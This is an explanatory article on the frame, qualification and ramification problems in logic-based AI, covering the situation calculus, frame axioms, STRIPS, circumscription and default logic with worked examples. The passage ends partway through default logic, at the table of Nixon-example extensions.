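# The frame, qualification and ramification problems in logic-based AI

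## Describing actions and their effects in logic

The frame, qualification and ramification problems are three difficulties in describing actions to a computer in formal logic. They belong to logic-based artificial intelligence, in which a program's knowledge consists of sentences in a logical language and the program works out what to do by drawing conclusions from them. The American computer scientist John McCarthy began this work at the end of the 1950s. All three problems come from details that people leave out when they describe an action, because any listener would fill them in.

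### The advice taker

McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the advice taker. (He presented the paper at a conference in December 1958 and the proceedings came out in 1959, and writers date it 1958, 1959 or 1960.) Some existing programs already worked on logical formulas, such as Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theory Machine, which looked for proofs of theorems, and Gelernter's geometry program. In both, the know-how for working on the formulas was written into the program code. McCarthy wanted to express the know-how in sentences too, so that a user could improve the program's behaviour by telling it something, without knowing much about how it worked inside. On his website, he later described the paper as probably the first on AI to treat logic as the way to store information and not only as the subject matter.

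McCarthy's argument started from learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, but no existing or foreseeable program could discover anything as abstract as the principle of the opposition in checkers. McCarthy thought that a machine could discover an abstraction only if it could represent it fairly simply, and language was the only way he knew to express abstractions. He concluded that a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it. Declarative sentences also had practical advantages over instructions. Their meaning depends much less on their order, which makes it easier to add something later, and the person adding a sentence needs to know less about the current state of the system. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences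 of what it is told and what it already knows.

The worked example is a trip to the airport. The speaker is at a desk at home, the car is also at home, and the home and airport are in the same county. McCarthy wrote this down in sixteen premises. Some are facts, such as at(I,desk) and at(car,home). Two rules give the conditions for travel: a person can walk between two places inside a walkable area, and can drive between two places inside a drivable one if the car is at the starting point and the person is at the car. Another rule, did(go(x,y,z)) → at(I,y), connects going with arriving; z is the means of travel and the arrow means "if … then". A few general premises combine single steps into longer programs, and want(at(I,airport)) gives the goal. From these premises, the advice taker should derive that the speaker can walk to the car, that walking there puts the speaker at the car, that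 driving is then possible, and that the two steps together reach the airport. The last line of the deduction is do(go(desk,car,walking)), an order that the program carries out as soon as it derives it. As McCarthy later summarized the scheme in *Circumscription*, performing the act creates a new situation, and the program then decides again.

In the discussion after the talk, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He argued that the conclusion "walk to your car" did not follow from the premises in any serious sense. A taxi might be cheaper, the traveller might cancel the flight, and the right answer depended on the hour, the distance, the speed of the car and thousands of other things. Making the argument sound would require raising its complexity by many orders of magnitude. McCarthy agreed that practical problems needed a more complex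 model, but he thought the conceptual problems were already present in the toy example, and that whoever solved them there could easily add the complexity afterwards. Later research on actions mostly adopted McCarthy's assumption and used examples only a few lines long.

The paper left open how the program would pick out sixteen useful premises from everything in its memory, and how it would then carry out the deduction. McCarthy classed both as questions of heuristic. In 1969, *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, divided intelligence into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution, by search or otherwise.

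The frame, qualification and ramification problems are epistemological in the sense that they concern which sentences to write. A perfect theorem prover with unlimited time would not remove them, because it could derive only what follows from the sentences it was given.

### What follows from what

Logicians define "follows" using models. An interpretation of a set of sentences fixes which objects there are, which object each name refers to, and which predicates are true of which objects. An interpretation that makes every sentence in the set true is a model of the set. For example, a house with one dry red block, named A, is a model of the sentences "every block in the house is dry" and "A is a block in the house". So is a house with ten dry blocks, where A is the blue one.

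A set of sentences entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in all models of the set. The two sentences entail "A is dry", because A is dry in every interpretation that makes both of them true. They do not entail "A is red", because A is blue in some models. A conclusion that is true in nearly all the models, or in all the sensible ones, is not entailed.

Classical logic is also monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If we add "A is heavy" to the two sentences, "A is dry" still follows, because a new premise can only rule out models, and whatever was true in all the old models is true in all those that remain. Even adding "A is wet" does not cancel the conclusion. It contradicts the other two sentences, so no models remain, and every sentence, including "A is dry", then counts as true in all of them. Monotonicity suits mathematics, where a proved theorem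 stays proved. But everyday rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance, so researchers later developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion.

### Situations, fluents and do(a,s)

Bar-Hillel also complained that the airport example never mentioned time, and in a monotonic logic this omission is a technical fault. The sentence at(I,desk) has no argument for time. After the walk, the rule about going yields at(I,car), but at(I,desk) is still a premise, and adding premises cannot remove it. McCarthy fixed this, first in a 1963 memo and then in the paper with Hayes, by giving every changeable statement an extra argument for the situation in which it is true. The resulting language is the situation calculus. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a typed first-order logic. "First-order"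 means that its variables range over things, never over predicates, and "typed" means that each variable ranges over one kind of thing, such as objects, actions or situations.

McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation, written s, as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe a whole situation, so they aimed only to state some facts about it and derive others. Raymond Reiter, whose 1991 version of the calculus is now the usual one, defined a situation as the history of actions that led to it. The two definitions differ slightly, since painting a block blue twice may lead to the same state as painting it once but gives a different history. In both, S0 is the initial situation, before the robot has done anything.

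A fluent is a property or relation whose truth can differ between situations, such as the colour of a block or the position of a cup. Fluents can make descriptions of actions much shorter. In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, ten light bulbs, each on or off, have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 joint states, and a table of the effects of one switch would need an entry for each state. With a fluent for each bulb, one can describe the switch by its effect on the bulb it controls.

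The expression do(a,s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. This "do" is unrelated to the advice taker's "do", which was a command. Because do(a,s) is itself a situation, it can go inside another do. Read from the inside out, do(b,do(a,s)) is the situation that results from performing a in s and then b.

There are two ways to write that a fluent is true. The first gives the predicate a situation argument, as in Colour(A,Red,s). The second treats the fluent as an object and applies a general predicate to it, as in Holds(Colour(A,Red),s). The second form allows a sentence to begin "for every fluent f", which first-order logic does not permit with predicates. McCarthy (1982), in *Notes on Axiomatizing the Blocks World Relying on Circumscription*, used it to write a single rule covering all events and their effects: if e causes p, then in every situation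 s where e succeeds, p holds in result(e,s). His "result" is the same function as do, with its arguments in the same order.

What an action makes true or false goes into an effect axiom. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, gave the typical form, which in the present notation is

∀s (P(s) → Q(do(a,s)))

The sign ∀ means "for every", so for every situation s, if P is true in s, then Q is true after action a. The condition P(s) is a precondition. Some preconditions must hold for an action to have a particular effect, while others must hold for the action to be possible at all. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in their textbook on knowledge representation, describe a robot that drops and repairs things. Dropping an object breaks it if the object is fragile, but the robot can also drop a steel ball without breaking it. It cannot repair an object without glue. Many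 versions of the calculus use a separate predicate for the second kind of precondition, Poss(a,s), which means that it is possible to do a in s.

### The painted block

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses a small example in which a robot can paint object x in colour c, written Paint(x,c), or move object x to place p, written Move(x,p). Block A is initially red and in the house. Four sentences of logic describe the actions and this initial state.

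- ∀x ∀c ∀s Colour(x, c, do(Paint(x,c), s))
- ∀x ∀p ∀s Position(x, p, do(Move(x,p), s))
- Colour(A, Red, S0)
- Position(A, House, S0)

The first two sentences are effect axioms. Any object has colour c after the robot paints it c, and is at place p after the robot moves it to p. Neither axiom has a precondition, so we assume for now that the robot never runs out of paint and can move any object, however heavy. The other two sentences describe the initial situation.

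Suppose the robot paints A blue in S0. The painting axiom is true for every object, every colour and every situation, so it is true for this object, this colour and this situation. Putting A for x, Blue for c and S0 for s gives

Colour(A, Blue, do(Paint(A,Blue), S0))

The four sentences entail that the block is blue after the painting, because this is true in every model of them. Unlike in the airport example, the old premise Colour(A,Red,S0) can remain true without conflicting with the new sentence, because it is about S0 and the new sentence is about the situation after S0.

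The conclusion also does not imply by itself that A has stopped being red. Proving that requires two more sentences, one stating that nothing has two colours in the same situation and another stating that red and blue are different colours. Both must be written down for a theorem prover, although a human reader assumes them without noticing.

Axioms like these are enough to make plans, and in 1969 Green used them to do so by theorem proving. His program QA3, at the Stanford Research Institute, took a goal as a theorem to prove: that there exists a situation in which the goal is true. The proof procedure had to construct the situation as it went along. One example has an object at point b in the initial situation, and two axioms by which a robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. Asked for a situation with the object at d, QA3 returned

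push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s1))

where each push takes a situation as its last argument and yields the next one, so that push does the work of do. From the inside out, this is the plan: push the object from b to c, then from c to d. The proof goes through because the first push makes true exactly the one fact that the second push requires.

Three problems arise when such axioms have to cover more than a handful of actions and facts. The frame problem is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes posed it in 1969, and McCarthy's draft *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) traces its name to the coordinate frames of geometry. The qualification problem is how to state the conditions under which an action works without listing everything that could prevent it. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues credit this name to a 1977 paper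 by McCarthy. The ramification problem, which they credit to J. J. Finger in 1987, is how to describe an action without listing every indirect change that follows from the direct ones.

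## Why everything that does not change must be stated

Suppose the robot paints block A blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone who heard this would conclude that there is now a blue block in the garden, but the four sentences about the painted block do not entail this.

Call the situation after the painting s1 and the situation after the move s2:

s1 = do(Paint(A,Blue), S0)

s2 = do(Move(A,Garden), s1)

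The painting axiom gives Colour(A,Blue,s1), and the moving axiom gives Position(A,Garden,s2). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the formulas do not give the block's colour after the move. Nothing connects A's colour in s2 with its colour in s1, because the moving axiom is only about position and the painting axiom covers only situations that come directly after a painting, which s2 does not.

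To show that there is no proof that A is blue in s2, we need a model of the four sentences in which A is not blue in s2. Let A be the only object. It is red in S0 and after every move, and after a painting it has the colour that the robot has just put on it. It is in the house in S0 and after every painting, and after a move it is wherever the robot put it. Both effect axioms and both sentences about S0 are true in this interpretation, but A is red in s2 because the robot has just moved it.

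Adding that nothing has two colours at once and that red is not blue does not rule out this odd world, since both statements are already true in it. The sentences do not entail that A is red in s2 either, because the block stays blue in another model. In classical logic only a sentence can rule out a model, so leaving colour out of the moving axiom does not imply that moving leaves colour unchanged, even though a reader takes it that way.

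McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, ran into this problem while trying to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone. The plan was to look up the number in the telephone book and then dial it, which requires a telephone. The premises implied that the caller had a telephone at the start, but not that the caller still had it after looking up the number, so McCarthy and Hayes could not prove that the caller could dial. They had to add the hypothesis that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the book.

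### Frame axioms

Their hypothesis is a frame axiom, an axiom stating that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. The garden example lacks this one, which is meant for all x, y, c, p and s:

Colour(y, c, s) → Colour(y, c, do(Move(x,p), s))

Every object y keeps its colour when the robot moves x. Substituting A for both x and y, Blue for c, Garden for p and s1 for s lets us derive Colour(A,Blue,s2) from Colour(A,Blue,s1), which completes the proof.

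With only one block, one more frame axiom is enough, to the effect that painting a block does not change its position. With several blocks, two frame axioms are too few. The 1987 draft of *The Frame Problem Today* has four for the same two actions:

- Moving a block does not change the colour of any block.
- Moving a block does not change the position of any other block.
- Painting a block does not change the position of any block.
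- Painting a block does not change the colour of any other block.

The last axiom is necessary because painting A changes the colour of A only. Without it, there would be models in which painting A turns B green. So an action can require a frame axiom even for a fluent it affects. With n kinds of action and m fluents, the number of frame axioms can therefore reach nm, the count McCarthy and Hayes gave.

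For two actions and two fluents, the number of frame axioms, nm, is four. A household robot with 50 kinds of action and 200 fluents could need 10,000. If each action changes four fluents, there are only 200 effect axioms, or one for every fifty frame axioms. The count can double when a fluent is either true or false, because each case needs its own axiom. For example, one axiom states that a broken glass is still broken after the robot paints the table, and another states that an intact glass is still intact. McCarthy avoided the doubling in his draft by writing colour and location as functions with a value, so that a single equation covers both cases.

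Anyone who extends the theory also has to write more frame axioms. Adding one fluent, such as whether an object is wet, means going through all 50 actions and writing down which of them leave wet things wet. Adding one action means going through all 200 fluents. McCarthy had wanted the advice taker to accept a new fact from somebody who knew little about what the system already contained, but frame axioms make that impossible.

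In an abstract written in 1986, also called *The Frame Problem Today*, he accepted explicit frame axioms for a few actions and properties, but thought that writing them all for a general database of common sense was unreasonable and perhaps infeasible. He also argued that some shorter way must exist, because people are not conscious of large numbers of frame facts and leave them out when they explain what an action does.

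Even if someone wrote all 10,000 frame axioms, many of them would be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its colour. If we add an effect axiom for the pot, it implies that a red block moved into blue paint becomes blue, while the old frame axiom implies that the block stays red. These conclusions contradict the sentence that nothing has two colours. We then have to find the old axiom and restrict it to destinations that are not pots of paint. We have to edit it again to account for blocks that are moved through a paint spray or left in strong sunlight.

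We would prefer to write a single rule that an action leaves a fluent unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. AI researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Its exceptions cannot all be listed in advance, and a monotonic logic cannot express such a rule because its conclusions must still hold when new information is added. This difficulty led McCarthy and others to nonmonotonic logics that minimise abnormality, meaning exceptions to general rules.

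### Two suggestions from 1969

McCarthy and Hayes sketched two possible solutions. One was the coordinate frame that gave the problem its name. Changing a point's x coordinate leaves y and z the same, just as setting one variable to 5 in a program leaves the other variables unchanged. They proposed attaching fluents to a frame in the same way and describing each action by the fluents it changes, with all others on the frame presumed constant.

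McCarthy's 1987 draft has the details, using axioms for assignment that he had published in 1963. Write value(f,s) for the value of fluent f in situation s, and assign(f,v,s) for the situation that is just like s except that f has value v. Two of the axioms do most of the work:

value(f, assign(f,v,s)) = v

g ≠ f → value(g, assign(f,v,s)) = value(g,s)

Painting is then do(Paint(x,c),s) = assign(colour(x),c,s), and moving is the corresponding assignment to position(x), with any preconditions it needs. Individual actions don't need their own frame axioms, because the second assignment axiom covers them all.

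To use that axiom, however, a prover has to show that g and f are different fluents, that colour(A) is not position(B) and so on. With a separate axiom for each pair, 200 fluents would need 19,900 axioms, more than the 10,000 frame axioms. McCarthy left it as an exercise to express these differences with a number of axioms proportional to the number of fluents. One way is to give each kind of fluent its own number, since the prover can already show by arithmetic that the numbers differ.

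His more serious objection to frames was that whoever tells the system about a new fluent has to know which frame to attach it to, or the system needs a general mechanism for deciding. This again defeats the aim of adding facts independently. He also found frames too rigid to be a plausible model of human knowledge.

The other suggestion was to add operators such as "normally" and "consistent" to the language, so that a program could draw a conclusion if none of its information contradicted that conclusion. A person who has a telephone normally still has it a minute later, so the program could assume this until it received information to the contrary. McCarthy and Hayes did not give rules precise enough for a program to follow, but nonmonotonic logics made recognisably the same idea exact about a decade later.

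In the early 1970s, Hayes argued that a general solution should be possible because most events in the world change very little. If each of the 50 actions changed half of the fluents, a description of them would be long in any notation, because it would have to report about 5,000 changes. If each action changes only four fluents, there are 200 changes, and in the other 9,800 combinations of an action and a fluent, the fluent stays the same. A pattern that regular ought to have a short description. Hayes's argument gives a reason to look for one, but it doesn't show how to write it in a logic that doesn't treat unmentioned fluents as unchanged.

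### STRIPS

The best-known early answer came from work at the Stanford Research Institute on Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes around. Shakey's plans had come from Green's theorem prover QA3, and Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described two drawbacks of that approach. QA3 mixed the search for a good sequence of actions with the search for proofs about each situation, which was very inefficient. It also needed frame axioms, which they considered the more serious problem. Driving the robot across the room does not move the boxes, so QA3 needed an axiom stating this, and if a plan depended on where box B was, QA3 might have to prove again after every drive that B was still there.

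They designed a new program, STRIPS (for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), in which the formulas have no situation argument at all. The program keeps a list of formulas describing the world at one moment, called a world model, and changes the list when it considers an action. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, gave an example in which the robot is at location a and boxes B and C are at b and c:

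ATR(a), AT(B,b), AT(C,c)

Each action has a precondition, a delete list of formulas that may no longer be true afterwards, and an add list of formulas that become true. One example is pushing object k from m to n.

| Part of push(k,m,n) | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Precondition | ATR(m) and AT(k,m) |
| Delete list | ATR(m), AT(k,m) |
| Add list | ATR(n), AT(k,n) |

Suppose the goal is to have box B at location d. STRIPS first uses its theorem prover to check whether AT(B,d) follows from the current world model. It doesn't, so STRIPS searches for an action whose add list would allow the unfinished proof to continue, and finds push(B,b,d). The precondition of that push requires the robot to be at b. This becomes the next goal, and goto(a,b) achieves it. This method of choosing actions that reduce the difference between the current state and the goal comes from the General Problem Solver, an earlier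 program by Newell, Shaw and Simon.

Applying goto(a,b) removes ATR(a) and puts in ATR(b). Applying push(B,b,d) then removes ATR(b) and AT(B,b) and puts in ATR(d) and AT(B,d). The new world model is

ATR(d), AT(B,d), AT(C,c)

Box C is still at c because no action deleted the formula, so no proof or frame axiom is needed. Fikes and Nilsson, who designed STRIPS, called this principle the STRIPS assumption in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993). It holds that an action affects only the aspects of the world mentioned in its two lists. Someone describing a domain with 50 actions writes 50 descriptions and can ignore the 10,000 combinations. The AI researcher Drew McDermott named this the "sleeping dog" strategy, because the program changes the formulas that need changing and leaves the rest alone.

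The STRIPS assumption does not follow from any axiom. Nilsson and Fikes used ordinary program code instead of logic to update the world model, and used the theorem prover only for questions about a single world model, such as whether a precondition holds. They had wanted to stay within logic, but as they recalled in 1993, default logic and circumscription did not exist yet.

The assumption sometimes failed with a real robot. Shakey's actions often left the room in a different state from the planned one, so the team added a program to monitor the plan as Shakey carried it out. Before execution, the program worked backwards through the plan to find which formulas had to be true after each step for the remaining steps to succeed. After each step, it checked only those formulas, because most other facts about the room did not affect the plan.

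### Where the lists go wrong

A STRIPS world model can contain formulas that the program has derived from other formulas. If box B1 is at a and box B2 is next to it, STRIPS may derive NEXTTO(B1,B2) and store it. When the robot then pushes B1 across the room, the delete list removes AT(B1,a). But STRIPS copies forward every formula that is not on the list, so NEXTTO(B1,B2) stays in the model although it is now false.

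Fikes and Nilsson knew about this problem and had a remedy. They separated primitive predicates, such as AT and ATR, from the rest, and asked designers to put only primitive predicates on delete lists. Each derived formula was stored with a record of the primitive formulas it depended on. Before using NEXTTO(B1,B2) in a proof, STRIPS would check that both boxes were still where they had been when it derived the formula. The remedy works as long as every nonprimitive formula in the model has such a record. The designer must also decide in advance which facts are basic, much as with McCarthy's frames.

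Facts from outside can cause worse trouble. Suppose a user truthfully tells the system that B1 is next to B2, and the system adds the formula to its model without recording what it depends on. After the push, the model contains both the old NEXTTO formula and the new position of B1. If the model also contains a general rule that boxes next to each other are close together, it is now inconsistent, and the theorem prover can prove any goal. In a remark he later added to *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, McCarthy (1985) credited the logician Vladimir Lifschitz with the general point that adding a true statement to a working STRIPS system can break it. McCarthy considered this a defect of any system that updates its facts by something other than deduction.

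In 1987, Lifschitz worked out the conditions under which a STRIPS description gives true results. Deleting whatever might become false is too loose a rule once the model contains compound formulas, because an action can falsify a great many of them. Under his conditions, an action must preserve every simple fact, such as AT(C,c), that is not on its delete list. A compound formula, such as the rule that a box is never in two places, may be in the model only if it is true in every possible state of the world. If these conditions hold and the initial model and the add lists are correct, everything in the final model is true. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a machine-checked proof of this soundness theorem. Fikes and Nilsson credited Lifschitz with finally making their idea precise, and in 1993 called their own solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed".

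The condition also explains why STRIPS handles incomplete knowledge awkwardly. Suppose the program has the information that box B is at either b or c, but not which. "AT(B,b) or AT(B,c)" is a compound formula that is true now but may be false later, so Lifschitz's condition excludes it. The 1970 design deleted any such formula that contained an atom on the delete list. If the robot clears everything away from b, the program therefore deletes the whole "or" formula and loses the information that if B was at c, it is still there. Nilsson and Fikes accepted that their rule would sometimes delete too much, because they wanted to ensure that a consistent model stayed consistent.

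McCarthy's note shows how much the method gains from complete knowledge. He wrote STRIPS updating as one axiom in the situation calculus, with db(p,s) meaning that proposition p is in the database for situation s. If the precondition of an action fails, the database stays the same. If it holds, then

db(p, do(a,s)) ↔ (db(p,s) ∧ ¬deleted(p,a,s)) ∨ add(p,a,s)

After an action, the database contains exactly the propositions that the action adds and the old ones that it does not delete. McCarthy applied this axiom to four blocks, with a on b, b on c, and c and d on the table, and proved that five moves put all four into a single tower with d at the bottom. The proof is ordinary monotonic deduction. It works because the description of the initial state S0 lists every "on" fact, so a fact missing from the database can be treated as false. Reiter's successor state axioms later took the same form,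 but they give exact conditions for a fluent to be true after an action, rather than for a proposition to be in a database.

McCarthy's 1987 draft also notes that STRIPS gives up some expressive power. STRIPS formulas describe one situation at a time, so they cannot compare two situations, for example by stating that the box is now closer to the door than it was before the robot pushed it. A logic with situation arguments can express this comparison in an ordinary sentence.

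### The number of axioms and the amount of computation

Frame axioms cause two difficulties that are easy to run together. The representational problem is how many axioms somebody has to write to describe what stays the same. The inferential problem is how much computation a program needs to carry the unchanged facts forward. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows McDermott in calling the latter the computational aspect. Philosophers have also used the name "frame problem" for a wider question, how a mind determines what is relevant.)

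A solution to the representational problem need not solve the inferential one. Suppose a short program generated all 10,000 frame axioms from the 200 effect axioms, or a single axiom replaced them. The author would no longer have to write them out, but a theorem prover asked for the colour of block A after 1,000 actions might still have to prove that action 1 left it unchanged, then that action 2 did, and so on up to action 1,000. McDermott expected most steps in such proofs to show that something was still true, and concluded that the frame problem was mainly a problem for people who insisted on logic. In STRIPS, the formula about A's colour stays on the list and requires no computation until it is used.

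McCarthy thought that McDermott had underestimated logic. If all 1,000 actions consist of moving blocks, a person sees at once that no colours have changed, without going through the moves one at a time. A good axiomatization should allow the same shortcut. To do so, it needs to treat sets of fluents and sequences of actions as objects that sentences can be about. One can then prove a general theorem that a sequence of moves of any length affects only the locations of blocks, and use it to show in a single step that A's colour persists. His other example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. A person can tell that solving it doesn't change the disks' colours without knowing the solution.

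This shows that short proofs can exist. McCarthy expressly set aside the question of how a program would find them, and he acknowledged that the machinery, including a good deal of set theory, went beyond anything in existing axiom systems for AI. The shortcut also depends on the regularity that Hayes had pointed to. McCarthy expected somebody to prove what he called a "damnfool complexity theorem" about a world where it is random which actions affect which fluents, and where each effect depends on the values of all the other fluents. In such a world, proving that one fluent had kept its value through a sequence of actions could require tracing every fluent through every step. He did not count this against logic, because people could not easily tell what had changed there either.

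## Logics in which a conclusion can be withdrawn

The everyday rule that birds fly, like the law of inertia, has an open-ended list of exceptions. Many standard examples in this area are about birds because they show this difficulty without involving actions or situations.

In first-order logic, the obvious way to write the rule is ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)). If we add that penguins are birds and don't fly, it follows that there are no penguins, and telling the system about one makes it inconsistent. We could list the exceptions instead:

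Bird(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) ∧ ¬Ostrich(x) ∧ … → Flies(x)

As Reiter pointed out in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), this rule doesn't give the conclusion we want either. Suppose all we know about Tweety is that she is a bird. To conclude that she flies, we would have to prove that she is not a penguin, not an ostrich and so on, and we don't have the information to do that. Completing the list of exceptions would not help, and neither would replacing it with ¬Ab(x), meaning that x is not abnormal, because we would then have to prove that Tweety is not abnormal.

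Choosing better axioms would not help in a monotonic logic. If some axioms together with Bird(Tweety) entailed Flies(Tweety), they would still entail it after we added Penguin(Tweety), even though we would then want to conclude that Tweety does not fly. We therefore have to change the definition of entailment.

In 1972, the Swedish computer scientist Erik Sandewall proposed rules of the form "A and Unless B ⇒ C", which allow a program to infer C if it has inferred A and cannot infer B. Reiter noted the awkward consequence that what counts as a theorem can depend on the order in which the program applies its rules. Suppose one rule lets a program infer B if it cannot infer A, and another lets it infer A if it cannot infer B. If the program applies the first rule first, it infers B and can no longer infer A. If it starts with the second rule, it infers A instead.

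More exact theories appeared in 1980, when one issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* carried papers by McCarthy on circumscription, Reiter on default logic, and McDermott and Jon Doyle on a third system. In *Default non-monotonic logic*, a review from the end of that decade, Mott described solving the frame problem as the eventual aim of all such logics.

A rule can express a convention rather than how often something happens. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, imagined a customer who orders a bird cage and receives one without a top. The customer need not pay, even if the order didn't say that the bird could fly. A customer whose bird is a penguin is expected to say so. This convention would still work if most customers kept penguins, though less efficiently. McCarthy did not object to using probabilities when they were known,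 but he wanted a method that worked when they were not.

### Circumscription

Circumscription restricts the ordinary models of a set of axioms to the minimal ones, in which a chosen predicate, usually Ab, is true of as few things as possible. A conclusion follows if it is true in all the minimal models. If a new premise forces an exception, models that were not minimal before can become minimal, and an old conclusion may no longer follow.

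"As few as possible" refers to set inclusion, not the number of exceptions. One model is smaller than another if its extension of Ab, the set of things Ab is true of, is a proper subset of the other's. If only Tweety is abnormal in one model and only Polly and Joe are abnormal in another, neither model is smaller, even though the first has fewer exceptions.

A formula can express this condition. Let A(Ab,Z) be the conjunction of all the axioms, where Z stands for the other predicates that may vary. The circumscription of Ab is

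A(Ab,Z) ∧ ∀ab ∀z [A(ab,z) ∧ ∀x (ab(x) → Ab(x)) → ∀x (Ab(x) → ab(x))]

The lower-case ab and z are variables that range over predicates, which makes the formula second-order. A(ab,z) is the axioms with Ab and Z replaced by ab and z. The formula means that the axioms are true, and that if a predicate ab also satisfies them (with some choice of z) and is true only of things that Ab is true of, then ab is true of all those things. This makes it impossible to remove an exception and still satisfy the axioms.

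Consider these axioms about Tweety, each meant for all x:

- Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x)
- Penguin(x) → Bird(x)
- Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)
- Bird(Tweety)

We minimise Ab, let Flies and Penguin vary, and keep Bird fixed. To use the formula, we need substitutes for Ab, Flies and Penguin. Let ab(x) and penguin(x) be false for everything, and let flies(x) be true of exactly the birds. All four axioms are true under this substitution, so the formula implies that Ab is true of nothing. Tweety is therefore not abnormal, and the top axiom gives Flies(Tweety).

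If we add Penguin(Tweety), the axioms entail that Tweety is a bird and does not fly, so she must be abnormal. The substitution with no exceptions therefore no longer satisfies the axioms. We can minimize abnormality by making Tweety the only abnormal thing and the only penguin, with all other birds flying. We therefore withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies and conclude that she does not. If there is another bird, Polly, we can still conclude that she flies, provided an axiom states that Polly and Tweety are different birds.

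### Which predicates may vary

The conclusions depend on which predicates are allowed to vary. Suppose Flies is fixed and we do not yet know that Tweety is a penguin. There is a model in which she does not fly and is therefore abnormal. We could make her normal only by letting her fly, which would change Flies. The model is therefore minimal, and Flies(Tweety) does not follow. Fixing Penguin also blocks this conclusion, because a model in which Tweety is a penguin is then minimal too, although we have not been told that she is one.

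The 1980 definition of circumscription held every predicate fixed except the ones being minimised. McCarthy's 1986 version allowed other chosen predicates to vary as well. He compared the method to a minimum problem in calculus, where some quantities take whatever values achieve the minimum and others are parameters. He thought the predicate Flies had to vary because the axioms were meant to determine what flies.

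Letting too many predicates vary also has odd results. If Penguin can vary, our axioms imply that there are no penguins until we state that something is a penguin. McCarthy's axioms also include the rule that things in general don't fly, which makes every bird an exception. If all the kinds of bird can vary as well, the smallest models contain no birds. The result depends on which predicates we allow to vary, and that decision is not a sentence of the logic. McCarthy suggested storing such decisions in a separate "policy" database for the program to consult, but called the idea "somewhat unsatisfactory".

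He also gave Ab more precise arguments. A bird that is abnormal because it cannot fly may still have ordinary feathers, so he wrote Ab(aspect1(x)), Ab(aspect2(x)) and so on, with one aspect for each rule. Proving an exception to one rule then leaves the others in force.

McCarthy had hoped that one method would be enough to formalise common sense, which was to write the rules with Ab, let every predicate vary and minimise Ab. He then found a counterexample. Things normally don't fly, canaries normally do, and Tweety is a canary. In one minimal model, Tweety is an unusual thing that flies, and in another she is an unusual canary that doesn't. The first is the common-sense answer, but minimising Ab does not select it over the second. He could get the right answer by minimising exceptions about canaries before exceptions about things in general, a method he called prioritized circumscription,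 but he had no general way of stating the priorities.

### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, put the exceptions into rules of inference instead of axioms. A default has the form

A : B / C

and means that if the reasoner believes A, and B is consistent with what it believes, then it may believe C. A is the prerequisite, B the justification and C the consequent. (A default may have several justifications, each of which has to pass the test on its own.) "Birds fly" becomes Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x), with one copy of the rule for each named individual. A default theory consists of a set W of ordinary sentences, which the reasoner is certain of, and a set D of defaults.

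The difficult part is what B has to be consistent with. Checking it against W alone is too weak, because other defaults may already have given the reasoner a reason to reject B. It should be consistent with everything the reasoner ends up believing, but that depends on which defaults it applies. Reiter dealt with the circle by starting from a guess. Let E be a guess at the final set of beliefs, and test it as follows:

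1. Strike out each default whose justification E contradicts.
2. Treat each remaining default as an ordinary rule that allows the step from A to C.
3. Collect everything that W yields by these rules and classical logic. Call the result Γ(E).

A guessed set of beliefs E is an extension of the theory if Γ(E) = E. Suppose W contains only Bird(Tweety). If we guess that this sentence and its logical consequences are the only beliefs, the default applies and adds Flies(Tweety), so the guess is not an extension. If we guess that Tweety also flies, we get back the same set, so it is an extension. If we then add to W that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, every extension must contain ¬Flies(Tweety). This blocks the default, and in the only extension Tweety does not fly.

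The test also excludes beliefs that nothing supports. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, illustrate this with an empty W and a single default. The default might be that if it is consistent that the road is clear, the bus is on time. Suppose a reasoner believes that the road is blocked, along with whatever follows logically. This set satisfies the default, since the default does not apply, and no smaller set contained in it does. But applying Γ to the set gives a set without the belief that the road is blocked, because neither W nor the default gives any reason for it, so the original set is not an extension.

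### One theory, two extensions

Reiter's best-known example is about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. W contains these two facts, and D contains the rules that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not:

- Quaker(x) : Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)
- Republican(x) : ¬Pacifist(x) / ¬Pacifist(x)

Every extension consists of the consequences of W together with the consequents of some of the defaults, so there are four guesses to test.

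| Guess about Nixon | Defaults that remain | What they add to W | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief about pacifism | Both | A contradiction | No |
| Pacifist | Quaker | Pacifist | Yes |
| Not a pacifist | Republican | Not a pacifist | Yes |
| Both pacifist and not | Neither | Nothing | No |

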